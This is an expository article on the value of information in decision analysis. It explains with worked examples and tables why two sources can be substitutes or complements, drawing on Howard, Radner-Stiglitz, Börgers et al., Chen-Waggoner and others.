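# Why the value of two pieces of information is not the sum of their separate values

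## What information is worth, and when the values of two sources add up

Decision analysis is the study of choice under uncertainty. The decision-maker has several options and does not know which would turn out best, but can put probabilities on the possibilities. Often they must first decide whether to gather more information. An oil company can order a seismic survey before it drills, and a health ministry can pay for a trial before it buys a drug. The value of information measures what such a step is worth, in the same units as the decision's payoff, so that it can be compared with the step's cost.

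Analysts usually calculate the value of information for one source at a time. A source is anything one can consult before deciding, such as a test, a study, an expert or the true value of an unknown quantity. The value of two sources together is generally not the sum of their separate values. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the framework for valuing information in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard pointed out that the value of learning two things together can differ from the sum of their separate values even when the two are statistically independent.

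### The definition

The value of information is the best expected payoff if the decision-maker consults the source before deciding, minus the best expected payoff if they decide now. This is the value before subtracting the source's cost.

Suppose a company can launch a product or drop it. Launching earns 100 if the product catches on and loses 100 if it does not, and dropping it earns nothing. Before consulting any source, the company gives the product a 0.6 probability of catching on, which is its prior. Launching now has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. With perfect information, the company would know whether the product will catch on and launch only if it will, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 100 = 60. Perfect information is therefore worth 60 − 20 = 40, and no market test can be worth more.

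A real test leaves some uncertainty. Suppose it has two equally likely results: one raises the probability of success to 0.8, and the other lowers it to 0.4. These revised probabilities are called posteriors. After the good result, the company launches and expects 60. After the bad one, a launch would lose an expected 20, so the company drops the product and gets 0. The company therefore expects 30 with the test, compared with 20 without it, so the test is worth 10.

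Suppose a weaker test moves the probability to 0.7 one time in three and to 0.55 otherwise. The company launches either way, since both figures are above 0.5, the decision boundary at which the best choice switches. It expects 40 or 10, which averages to 20, the same as before the test. The company learns something about its product, but the test has no value because no result could change the company's decision.

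The value of information is never negative for someone who maximises expected payoff and gets the information free, since they can ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway. De Lara (2026) gives a geometric version of this argument in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*. The expected payoff of each option is a straight line when plotted against the probability, and the best attainable payoff is the upper edge of these lines, which can only bend upwards. The posteriors average out to the prior, so the average height of the edge at the posteriors is at least its height at the prior. In the company's case, the edge is flat up to 0.5 and then climbs. The stronger test's posteriors fall on both sides of the bend, while the weaker test's posteriors all fall on one straight stretch.

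Information can have zero value in real decisions. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, compared three candidate sites for a Swiss nuclear waste repository by the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Two uncertain geological factors, taken together, changed that probability considerably at all three sites. But the same site was safest at every combination of the two, apart from statistical noise, so learning both was worth nothing for the choice of site. Learning all the uncertain factors in the model at once was also worth nothing for that choice. Someone who needed the probability itself, say for a safety licence, would have had a different decision to make and might well have valued the same information.

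The most a risk-averse person would pay for a source and the gain in expected utility it brings are different measures of its value. Abbas and Hazen show in *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* that the two measures are guaranteed to rank sources the same way across different decisions only if utility is linear in money. The examples that follow assume that it is.

### Howard's bidding problem

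In Howard's example, a construction firm bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The firm doesn't know its own cost of doing the work or the lowest bid its rivals will make. If it wins, it earns its bid minus its cost, and if it loses, it earns nothing. The cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the lowest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and the two are independent.

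With no information, a bid of b wins with probability 1 − b/2 and, if it wins, earns b − 1/2 on average, because the average cost is 1/2. Expected profit is therefore (b − 1/2)(1 − b/2). Its maximum, at b = 5/4, is 3/4 × 3/8 = 9/32, or 27/96.

Suppose the firm learns its cost, c, before bidding. It now maximises (b − c)(1 − b/2), which gives a bid of 1 + c/2 and an expected profit of (2 − c)²/8. This profit averages 7/24, or 28/96, over all costs from 0 to 1. Learning the cost is worth 1/96.

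Suppose instead that the bidder learns the lowest rival bid. If that bid is above 1/2, the bidder's expected cost, it bids just under the rival. Otherwise it stays out. The rival bid is above 1/2 with probability 3/4, and in those cases it exceeds 1/2 by an average of 3/4, so expected profit is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, or 54/96. This is 27/96 more than the bidder expects with no information, so learning the rival bid is worth 27/96.

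If the firm learns both its cost and the rivals' lowest bid, it undercuts the rivals whenever that bid exceeds its cost. For a given cost c, the firm wins with probability (2 − c)/2 and earns an average margin of (2 − c)/2 when it does, so its expected profit is (2 − c)²/4. The average over all costs is 7/12, or 56/96.

| What the firm learns before bidding | Expected profit | Value of information |
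|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27/96 | 0 |
| Its own cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The separate values add up to 28/96, but the joint value, the value of the two sources consulted together, is 29/96. The extra 1/96 arises because knowing the rival bid doubles the gain from learning the cost. If the firm expects a cost of m, knowing the rival bid doubles its expected profit from (2 − m)²/8 to (2 − m)²/4, whatever m is. Expected profit therefore rises from 27/96 to 54/96 if the firm doesn't learn its cost, and from 28/96 to 56/96 if it does. Learning the cost adds 1/96 without the rival bid and 2/96 with it, even though the rival bid gives no information about the cost.

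How the firm uses its cost figure also depends on whether it knows the lowest rival bid. A firm that knows only its cost can adjust its bid between 1 and 3/2 instead of always bidding 5/4, but small changes around the best bid make little difference to profit. A firm that already knows the lowest rival bid uses its cost to decide whether the job is worth taking at that price. If that bid is 0.6, a firm that goes by its average cost of 0.5 takes the contract and loses money four times in ten, and it would avoid those losses if it knew its actual cost.

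### Taking the sources one after the other

The joint value splits into two steps. Write X and Y for the sources and V for the value of information. The joint value is the rise in best expected payoff from deciding now to deciding with both. One can stop on the way at the payoff with X alone. The rise up to that point is V(X). The rest is the conditional value of Y, written V(Y | X), the expected extra value of Y once the decision-maker has consulted X. So

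V(X, Y) = V(X) + V(Y | X).

This identity follows from the definitions and holds for any payoffs and probabilities, whether or not the sources are independent. Considering Y first gives V(X, Y) = V(Y) + V(X | Y).

Define the interaction as the joint value minus the sum of the two separate values. Putting each version of the identity into that definition gives

interaction = V(Y | X) − V(Y) = V(X | Y) − V(X).

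The interaction is thus the amount by which either source changes the value of the other, and it is the same whichever comes first. If a survey makes an expert more useful, for example, the expert also makes the survey more useful. Two sources are substitutes if their interaction is negative and complements if it is positive.

In the bidding problem, learning the cost first raises the value of learning the rival bid from 27/96 to 28/96, and learning the rival bid first raises the value of learning the cost from 1/96 to 2/96. The two increases are necessarily equal, but the first is less than 4% and the second is 100%. A firm deciding whether to pay for a careful cost estimate would therefore want to know whether it will also learn the rival bid.

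A conditional value is an average over what the first source might reveal. If the lowest rival bid is above 1, the contract is profitable at any possible cost, so learning the cost is worth nothing. If that bid is 1/2, learning the cost is worth 12/96. The figure of 2/96 is the average over all possible values of that bid, and the symmetry holds only for such averages.

Free information never has negative value, even to someone who already has another source, so a conditional value is never below zero. The joint value of two sources is therefore at least the larger of their separate values, and equals it when the less valuable source adds nothing to the other. The separate values set no upper limit on the joint value. For example, someone who has to guess whether two tossed coins landed alike gets no help from seeing one coin, but knows the answer after seeing both.

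### Two cases where the values do add

The first case is a pair of decisions that have nothing to do with each other. De Lara considers a decision-maker who chooses an action in each of two problems and receives the sum of the two payoffs. The choice in one problem does not restrict the choice in the other, so the best total payoff, at any set of beliefs, is the sum of the two best payoffs. It follows that any piece of information is worth to the pair what it is worth to the first problem plus what it is worth to the second. (De Lara's theorem goes further: one decision problem values every possible source at least as highly as another does if and only if it amounts to that other problem with a separate one added alongside.)

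That result concerns one piece of information and two decisions. For the values of two sources to add up, each source must also bear on only one of the decisions, and everything to do with the first decision must be independent of everything to do with the second. Then each source is useless for the other's decision, and the joint value is the sum of their separate values.

Abbas and Hazen give an example with two departments of one organisation. The first department can do nothing, or take a gamble that wins or loses $1,000 at even odds. The second can have $1,000 for certain, or take a gamble that wins $2,000 nine times in ten and loses $2,000 otherwise. If the organisation cares only about expected payoff, learning the outcome of the first gamble is worth $500, learning the outcome of the second is worth $300, and learning both is worth $800. Each department can therefore value its own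 information, and headquarters can add the two values. This works because neither department's choice limits the other's. If a shared budget allowed only one of the two gambles, learning the first outcome would be worth $200, learning the second would be worth $300, and learning both would be worth $350.

The other case is estimating a sum. Suppose the task is to report a single number, and the penalty is the square of the error. As Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) explain in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, the best number to report is then the mean, the expected penalty is the variance, and the value of a source is the expected reduction in variance. Suppose the number is the total cost of two independent pieces of work, whose costs have standard deviations of 3 and 4. The variances are 9 and 16, and the variance of the total is 25. Learning the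 first cost is therefore worth 9, learning the second 16, and learning both 25.

Every part of that description is needed. Suppose the same two costs both follow bell curves, but the penalty is the size of the error instead of its square. The expected penalty is then about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the total. That standard deviation is 5 at the start, 4 after learning the first cost, 3 after learning the second, and 0 after learning both, so the sources are worth about 0.8 and 1.6 separately and 4 together. Squared error is also not enough if the unknown is not a sum of independent parts. *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 2013) examines when repeated signals about one unknown lose value as they accumulate under squared error, which would be a pointless question if squared error alone made values add.

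In *The value of information from multiple sources of uncertainty in decision analysis*, Samson, Wirth and Rickard (1989) studied whether the values of perfect information from separate sources add up. They concluded that the values add only under certain conditions, and that for a large proportion of decision problems they do not add even approximately. They attributed this to the nonlinearities and discontinuities in these problems.

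In more recent worked examples, the separate values sometimes add up to roughly the combined value and sometimes do not. Jackson and colleagues model a policy to halve air pollution from transport, which a government would adopt if it expected the policy to prevent at least 500 strokes a year. Learning the share of pollution due to transport is worth the equivalent of 14 strokes prevented, learning how stroke risk depends on exposure is worth 5, and learning the background level of pollution is worth less than 1. These values add up to less than 20, but learning everything at once is worth 31, so adding the separate values would miss more than a third of the combined value.

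The values come much closer to adding up in Straub and colleagues' model of a choice among three protection systems of different strength and price. The separate values of five uncertain features of the systems and their surroundings sum to 878,000 euros, and knowing all five is worth about 920,000 euros, a gap of about 5%. The model also includes the largest load the chosen system will have to bear. Nobody could learn this in advance, but knowing it would be worth 1.88 million euros. Adding the 0.92 million for the other five gives 2.8 million, whereas knowing all six is worth only 2.3 million. The same model therefore has interactions of both signs, and the small gap for the first five factors would have been a poor guide to the effect of adding the sixth.

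## How the decision makes two sources substitutes or complements

Some pairs of sources interact the same way in every decision, but many ordinary pairs can switch between being substitutes and complements when only the closeness of the options changes. If the options are close, either source alone may be enough to decide between them, so that the other adds little. If one option is well ahead, it may take both sources to change the choice.

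### Two readings of the same unknown

Suppose the world is in one of two states, A or B, and the decision-maker earns 1 for naming the true state and 0 otherwise. Two readings are available, each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent.

At even odds, a guess earns 0.50 on average and following one reading earns 0.70, so each reading is worth 0.20. With two readings, both are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. They contradict each other with probability 0.42, which puts the decision-maker back at even odds. The expected payoff is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70, the same as with one reading. The pair is also worth 0.20, so the second reading adds nothing.

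Now suppose the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A. Naming A without any reading earns 0.8. One reading for B lowers the probability of A to 0.63, so A is still the better answer and a single reading is worth nothing. Two readings for B lower it to 0.42, so the decision-maker switches to B. The probability of getting two readings for B is 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098 with B true and 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072 with A true. Switching therefore gains 0.098 and loses 0.072, so the pair is worth 0.026.

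| Probability of A at the start | One reading | Sum of separate values | Both readings | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.200 | −0.200 |
| 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.142 | −0.058 |
| 0.66 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.107 | +0.027 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.084 | +0.084 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.026 | +0.026 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two readings change from substitutes to complements when the probability of A rises above about 0.64. At 0.66, one contrary reading is only just enough to overturn A, so acting on it gains little, but two contrary readings make a much stronger case. At 0.90, even two contrary readings leave A ahead, and the values add only because they are all zero.

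Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, tested this pattern on 156 students in Guatemala and the United States. Each student guessed whether a jar was red or blue, when it was equally likely to be either. Sixty of the jar's 100 balls matched its colour, so a random draw indicated the right colour 60% of the time. Students got four draws free and could buy up to five more. The experimenters varied how many of the free draws came before students decided how many to buy.

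Two of the resulting situations left the student equally confident, with a probability of 0.69 for the favoured colour. In one, the free draws had split three to one and no more were coming. Buying one or two draws was useless because they could at most produce a tie. In the other, the student had seen two draws of the same colour and would get two more for free. One bought draw could combine with those two to make three draws of the other colour, enough to reverse the guess.

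Students bought at least one draw 53.5% of the time when free draws were still to come and 34.5% when none were. The gap was smaller, 40.8% against 31.3%, when Aycinena and colleagues compared the same people in both situations. At even odds, the promise of free draws instead reduced buying, as the theory predicts. Students bought more often than they would have if they were maximising expected payoff, and risk aversion did not explain why. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

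### Why a little information can be worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz generalized the case of the worthless single reading in *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984). They considered information that comes in continuous amounts, such as hours of market research, and proved that under certain conditions the marginal value of the first small amount is zero. If a larger amount is worth something, the value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. Two equal amounts of some size are therefore worth more together than twice the value of one.

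The theorem's two main conditions are that the amount of information increases smoothly from zero and that a tiny change in beliefs doesn't make the best action jump. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, extended the theorem to settings with infinitely many states or results, and built examples in which it fails. In one, the decision-maker is exactly indifferent at the start, so even the slightest information settles the choice and has value, as the readings do at even odds. In another, a small amount of information gives a small chance of learning the state outright, which has value however small the chance.

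Chade and Schlee also give a decision in which the returns to information never diminish, which can be read as choosing the size of a venture. A venture of size a earns 2a, but loses a² if a hazard is present. Each observation equals 1 if the hazard is present and 0 if it is absent, plus standard normal noise. Each observation is then worth e (about 2.7) times as much as the one before, so any two observations are complements whatever the prior. This happens because the payoff without a hazard has no upper limit, and growing confidence that there is no hazard justifies ever larger ventures. Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith proved that the marginal value of further observations does eventually fall when there are finitely many states and actions.

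How one measures information also matters. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far it is expected to move beliefs, for instance by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and lets the decision-maker have the most useful information of each amount. Value is then concave in the amount, meaning that returns never increase, and the first small amount has positive value. At 4 to 1 odds, for example, a 70% reading reduces entropy by about 11% on average, as does an 11% chance of learning the true state. The reading is worth nothing, while the chance of learning the true state is worth about 0.021.

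Whitmeyer's concavity result applies to information designed for the decision at hand. If each amount of information comes in its least useful form, the first small amount is worth nothing at almost every prior. Someone with two fixed readings cannot exchange them for a small chance of certainty, so the result does not imply that those readings are substitutes.

### A project with two unknowns

The same change of sign occurs when the two sources concern different things. Suppose a firm can go ahead with a project, which pays m + X + Y, or drop it, which pays nothing. Here m is a known mean, and X and Y are independent unknowns, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

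Robert Schlaifer derived the value of perfect information for this kind of decision in 1959. As Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, sets it out, learning an unknown with standard deviation σ is worth

σ[φ(c) − cΦ(−c)], where c = |m|/σ.

Here φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c, and Φ(−c) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −c. The ratio c measures how far the decision is from indifference, in standard deviations of what the firm would learn. That standard deviation, σ, is 1 for X or Y alone and √2 for both together, because the variances of independent unknowns add.

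| Distance of the mean from zero | X or Y alone | Sum of separate values | Both together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.798 | 0.564 | −0.234 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.200 | +0.033 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.050 | +0.033 |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.009 | +0.008 |

The interaction changes sign at a distance of about 0.72, where the firm's current choice has a 30% chance of being wrong. At a mean of −2, the separate values add up to only a third of what the two unknowns are worth together. The proportional error keeps growing with distance, but the amounts involved become tiny.

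Whether X and Y are substitutes or complements depends on how the value of information grows with the variance that the firm resolves. At a mean of zero, the value is proportional to the standard deviation, so doubling the variance raises it by only 41%. When the mean is not zero, resolving a small variance is worth almost nothing, because a small unknown could hardly turn a bad project into a good one. The value then rises at an increasing rate until the resolved variance equals m², and at a decreasing rate after that. Radner and Stiglitz described this shape. X and Y are therefore certain to be complements if the mean is at least one standard deviation of the total payoff away from zero. That distance is 1.41 here, but they become complements well before the mean reaches it.

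*Additivity of Information Value in Two‐Act Linear Loss Decisions with Normal Priors* (Keisler, 2005) derives conditions under which, in this class of decisions, perfect information about two independent risks is worth more than the sum of the values of perfect information about each. The paper also gives an approximate condition and shows how several applied problems reduce to the same form.

The separate values of two sources can nearly add up to their joint value by coincidence. Bickel describes an oil company considering a well whose value has a mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. If the company cares only about expected value, perfect information about the well is worth $3.96 million. Suppose half of the variance comes from the size of the reservoir and half from the price of oil. Learning either one alone would be worth about $2.00 million, so the sum is within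 1% of the joint value. If the mean were zero, the sum would be $11.3 million and the joint value $8.0 million. If the mean were $30 million, the sum would be $0.17 million and the joint value $0.59 million.

### What substitution requires

In every case so far where the sources were substitutes, each could have changed the decision alone. This holds in general. Suppose source X is worth nothing alone. Free information never has negative value, so having X as well as Y is worth at least as much as having Y:

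V(X, Y) ≥ V(Y) = V(X) + V(Y).

The interaction therefore cannot be negative. Two sources can be substitutes only if each could change the decision on its own. The joint value is at least the larger of the separate values, so it falls short of their sum by at most the smaller one. The shortfall is that large for the two readings at even odds.

*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) develops this result geometrically for decisions with a finite number of options. It expresses the interaction between sources X and Y as a "complement force" minus a "substitute force". The substitute force is the expected loss from sticking with the current choice after seeing X's result, which is the value of X alone, V(X). The complement force is the value of X to someone who will also have Y, V(X | Y). The split therefore restates the identity interaction = V(X | Y) − V(X). If no result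 of X alone can change the best option, the substitute force is zero and only the complement force remains.

The example has three states, three actions and two sources. One can read the states as a machine having fault A, fault B or no fault. Repairing A has a payoff of 12 if the machine has fault A, 0 if it has fault B and 3 if it has neither. Repairing B has the same payoffs with the faults reversed. Leaving the machine alone has a payoff of 9 if there is no fault and 3 otherwise. The two sources are tests, one for each fault. Each test is positive with probability 3/4 if the machine has that fault and 1/4 if it does not.

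| Starting probabilities (A, B, no fault) | Test A alone | Test B alone | Test B after test A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11, 2/11, 8/11 | 0 | 0.068 | 0.085 | +0.017 |
| 1/4, 1/6, 7/12 | 0.688 | 0.063 | 0.141 | +0.078 |
| 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.094 | −2.406 |

At the first set of probabilities, the machine is probably fine, and test A cannot change the decision to leave it alone. But a negative result on test A makes fault A unlikely, so the main question left is whether the machine has fault B or no fault. Test B is then worth 0.121, while after a positive result on test A it is worth nothing. Averaged over the two results, test B is worth 0.085, more than the 0.068 it is worth without test A.

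Crossing a boundary does not guarantee substitution. In the second row, either test alone can now change the decision, yet consulting test A more than doubles the value of test B. The tests bear on different choices, since a positive test A leads to repairing A and a positive test B leads to repairing B. In the third row, both tests bear mainly on which fault to repair. Once the result of test A is known, test B can change the decision only if both tests are negative, in which case it is best to leave the machine alone.

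A small change in the starting probabilities can reverse the sign of the interaction. In the second row, moving 0.11 of probability from "no fault" to fault A makes the interaction −0.076, although leaving the machine alone is still the best choice before testing. The sign changes because a negative result on test B is now enough to justify repairing A, which test A can already justify.

Shah and colleagues suggest from such cases, as a rule of thumb, that sources are substitutes if they resolve the same boundary and complements if they resolve different ones. They leave the exact criterion open, and the first half of the rule does not always hold. With the two 70% readings, there is only one boundary, between naming A and naming B. At a starting probability of 0.66, either reading alone can move the probability across that boundary, yet the two readings are still complements.

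Stronger sources are substitutes over a wider range of starting probabilities, although the paper also describes substitution as confined to "thin boundaries". Two readings that are each 70% accurate are substitutes when the starting probability is between 0.36 and 0.64. For two 90% readings the range is 0.16 to 0.84, about two thirds of the possible starting probabilities. At 4 to 1 odds, the weaker readings are complements, but the stronger ones are still substitutes, worth 0.10 each and 0.154 together, which is less than their sum of 0.20.

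The measure that Shah and colleagues use equals the true interaction when the sources are independent given the state. Whether they are independent can depend on how finely one describes the state. One example is the guess about whether two tossed coins landed alike, with a payoff of 1 for a correct answer. If the only states are "alike" and "different", neither coin alone gives any information about the state, and the measure is zero even though seeing both coins is worth 0.5. If the state records how each coin fell, the coins are independent given the state, and the measure gives the correct 0.5. Shah and colleagues also suggest that source A might be a substitute for source B while B is a complement to A. This cannot happen when the sources are independent given the state, because the interaction is the same whichever source comes first.

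The geometric result applies only when the list of options is finite, because it relies on regions of belief in which the best choice stays the same. Someone setting a price or a dose can usually adjust it a little in response to any news, so almost every source has some value alone. The inequality still holds in such decisions, but it rarely determines whether the sources are substitutes or complements. In Howard's bidding problem, for instance, each source is valuable alone, yet the two are complements.

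## Sources that overlap and sources that explain each other

The two 70% readings were substitutes at even odds and complements at 4 to 1. Other pairs are always substitutes or always complements, whatever the payoffs and the starting belief. Once a manager has read one copy of a report, a second copy is worthless to her, no matter what she has to decide. A coded message and its key, by contrast, are complements. Suppose the sender tosses a fair coin, reverses a yes-or-no answer if it lands heads, and records the toss as the key. The message is as likely to be reversed as not, so neither it nor the key gives any information about the answer alone, but someone who has both can work out the answer.

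### The same sign in every decision

Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013), in *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, built a definition on such cases. They call two sources complements if each makes the other more valuable in every decision problem, and substitutes if each makes the other less valuable in every decision problem. (A zero interaction is compatible with either.)

They convert the definition into a comparison of two lotteries, because nobody can check every decision one by one. In the first lottery, a coin toss gives the decision-maker either both sources or neither, and in the second it gives them one source or the other. The first is worth half of V(X, Y), and the second is worth half of V(X) + V(Y). The sources are therefore complements in every decision exactly when every decision-maker would value "both or neither" at least as highly as "one or the other".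 David Blackwell proved in 1953 that everyone values one source at least as highly as another exactly when adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. Checking this requires only the probabilities, not the payoffs. With the coded message, "one or the other" never reveals anything, while "both or neither" reveals the answer half the time. With two copies of a report, "one or the other" always delivers the report, while "both or neither" delivers it half the time.

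For two states and two possible results per source, Börgers and colleagues found that sources can be complements only if two results that point one way separately point the other way, or neither way, when they occur together. To see why, suppose instead that results which agree keep their meaning, and consider someone who is exactly undecided. If this person already has one source, the second can improve the choice only when the two conflict. Without the first source, the second would also help when they agree, so having the first makes the second less valuable. This happens with the 70% readings at even odds, so they cannot be complements in every decision.

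The sources in the following example do reverse. Two analysts each give a positive or negative report on a company whose accounts are either honest (state a) or doctored (state b). The two states are equally likely at the start. Honest accounts are untidy, and the analysts usually disagree about them. Doctored accounts present a single consistent picture, and the analysts tend to either both believe it or both see that it is false.

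| Reports | Probability if honest | Probability if doctored | Probability of honest accounts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| Only the first positive | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| Only the second positive | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| Both negative | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/5 |

Each analyst is positive with probability 0.5 if the accounts are honest and 0.4 if they are doctored. One positive report therefore raises the probability that the accounts are honest from 1/2 to 5/9, but two positive reports lower it from 1/2 to 1/3. An investor earns 1 for correctly guessing whether the accounts are honest. With no reports, the investor is right 50% of the time. Following one analyst raises this to 55%, so each report alone is worth 0.05. An investor with both reports should guess "honest" if they differ and "doctored" if they agree, and will be right 70% of the time. The pair is therefore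 worth 0.20, twice the sum of the separate values.

The two analysts are also complements in any other decision about these accounts. A choice between two options has a single decision boundary, the probability at which the better option changes. One report moves the probability of honest accounts to 5/9 or 5/11, so a single analyst has value only if the boundary lies between those figures, and the interaction is positive throughout that range. Outside it, neither analyst has value alone, so they cannot be substitutes. With more than two options, the curve of best attainable payoffs has several bends. When there are only two states, that curve is the sum of curves with one bend each, and the interaction is the sum of the interactions for those curves.

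Two sources are rarely substitutes in every decision. Börgers and colleagues found that in the same two-by-two setting, this requires something close to perfect correlation. An exact copy qualifies, and so does a noisy one. Suppose a clerk copies a 70% reading and gets it wrong one time in ten. The copy is right 66% of the time and is worth 0.16 at even odds to someone without the original. To someone who has the original, it is worth nothing in any decision, because it adds only the clerk's mistakes. At 4 to 1 odds, where neither reading alone can change the choice, an independent reading with the same 66% accuracy would add 0.011 to the value of the 70% reading.

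### Fixing the decision first

Few pairs of sources meet this strict standard. Chen and Waggoner (2017) object in *Informational Substitutes* that most pairs can be either substitutes or complements, depending on the decision. Temperature and dew point are complements for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, because rain is likely when the two are close. They may be substitutes for someone deciding how warmly to dress, with each making the other less useful.

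Chen and Waggoner therefore fix the decision and the prior, and call sources substitutes if the extra value of each never rises as the decision-maker learns more from the others. They give three versions, which differ in what counts as learning more. In the weak version, the decision-maker learns each source in full or not at all. With two sources, this condition depends only on the sign of the interaction. Their results on selecting sources use this version. The moderate version also allows partial facts, such as whether a barometer is above or below 30. The strong version adds noisy reports, such as the barometer reading with a random error.

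Disclosing only part of a source can change whether two sources count as substitutes. In one of Chen and Waggoner's examples, sources X and Y each contain the same fact and one half of a code, and the two halves together reveal a second fact. Say the shared fact is worth 3 and the coded fact is worth 2. Each source alone is worth 3 and the pair is worth 5, so they are substitutes by the weak definition. But they fail the moderate definition, because the value Y adds falls and then rises as more of X is known. Y adds 3 for someone who has nothing, 0 for someone who knows only the shared fact from X, since one half of the code is useless, and 2 for someone who has all of X. A seller who withheld the shared fact and offered only Y's half of the code would be selling a pure complement to X.

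Even the weak version hardly ever holds in every decision. Two sources together can usually move beliefs further than either can alone. When they can, there is always some possible decision in which only the larger shift would change the best action, so each source is worthless alone but the pair has value, as with the 70% readings at 4 to 1 odds. Two sources can be substitutes in every decision only if the pair never moves beliefs further than one of them could alone.

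Chen and Waggoner also state a stronger theorem, which is wrong if taken literally. They write that, under the moderate definition, sources are substitutes in every decision only if each one alone always leads to the same posterior as all of them together. But the clerk's noisy copy is a substitute for the original in every decision, as Börgers and colleagues' definition implies, and someone who has only the copy is less certain than someone who has both. The theorem still fails if partial disclosures are allowed, because the original adds at least as much to a degraded version of the copy as to the copy itself. Both teams agree that substitutes in every decision are very unusual, and that most substitution therefore depends on the decision. Complements are easier to find. For instance, Chen and Waggoner prove that two independent coin tosses are complements in every decision that depends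 only on whether they landed alike, even if both coins favour the same side by up to 3 to 1.

Their main application is to prediction markets. Traders take turns revising a public probability, and once the outcome is known, each earns the amount by which their revision improved the probability's score. Suppose Alice can trade first and last, with Bob in between. If she reveals what she knows in her first trade, she earns V(A), the value of her information alone. If she waits, Bob reveals his information and she then earns V(A | B). She earns more by going first if the two pieces of information are substitutes, and by waiting if they are complements. Alice could also reveal only part of what she knows, or a less precise version of it, which is why the general result needs the strong definition.

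Chen and Waggoner prove that if the traders' sources are strict substitutes in this strong sense, then in every equilibrium the traders reveal their information as early as they can. If the sources are strict complements, traders hold back as long as possible. Both results assume that traders can infer one another's information from the probabilities they announce. Conversely, if the sources are not strong substitutes, then for some order of trading, immediate revelation is not an equilibrium in which every trader's plan remains optimal at each step.

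The market's designer sets the decision problem by choosing how to score forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, sources that are independent given the outcome are always strong substitutes. Under squared error, they may not be. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9, and Alice and Bob each have a reading that is right 80% of the time, independently given the outcome. One reading reduces the expected squared error by 0.015, and both reduce it by 0.034. Alice would therefore earn 0.015 by going first and 0.019 by waiting until Bob has gone.

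### Correlated errors

Two sources of information can be substitutes even when they are independent. Chen and Waggoner give an example that can be read as a machine with two parts, each defective with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The machine is faulty if either part is defective. Scrapping it gains 4 if it is faulty and loses 12 if it is sound, so at the starting probability of 3/4 the owner is indifferent. Inspecting one part is worth 2, because half the time it reveals a defect and justifies scrapping the machine. Inspecting both is worth 3, which is less than the sum of their separate values, because one defect is enough to justify scrapping the machine.

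Correlation between errors does reduce what several sources can provide together. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed sources that each report the true quantity plus a normally distributed error. If the errors are equally large and every two of them have correlation r, then n sources are as precise as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

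independent ones. At r = 0.5, two sources are worth 1.33 independent sources, ten are worth 1.82, and no number is worth more than 2. At r = 0.8, the limit is 1.25. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, called the result surprising and offered a geometrical explanation. Another way to see it is to split each error into a part that all the sources share and a part of its own. Averaging more sources removes the separate parts, but the shared part stays however many sources one consults.

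The formula requires the correlation between experts' errors, which can differ from the correlation between their forecasts. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. If their errors had that correlation too, the thirteen would be worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. But good forecasts rise and fall together because the truth does, and two perfect forecasters would have a correlation of 1 and no errors. Broomell and Budescu suggest, from this and similar figures, that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. The figures overstate the case against doing so to the extent that the experts agree because they are right.

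The correlation between the two sources' errors affects their joint value, and therefore the interaction, but not the value of either source alone. Suppose we estimate a quantity with variance 1, under squared error, from two sources whose errors each have variance 4. With normal distributions, each source alone is worth 0.2, so the separate values add up to 0.4 whatever the correlation.

| Correlation between the errors | Both sources | Interaction |
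|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | −0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.150 |
| 0 | 0.333 | −0.067 |
| −0.25 | 0.400 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.500 | +0.100 |
| −1 | 1.000 | +0.600 |

When the sources' errors are negatively correlated, one source tends to be too high when the other is too low, so averaging them cancels much of the error. At a correlation of −1, the errors cancel completely, and two poor sources give the exact answer. The sources are still substitutes when the correlation is zero, so they can be complements only when it is negative.

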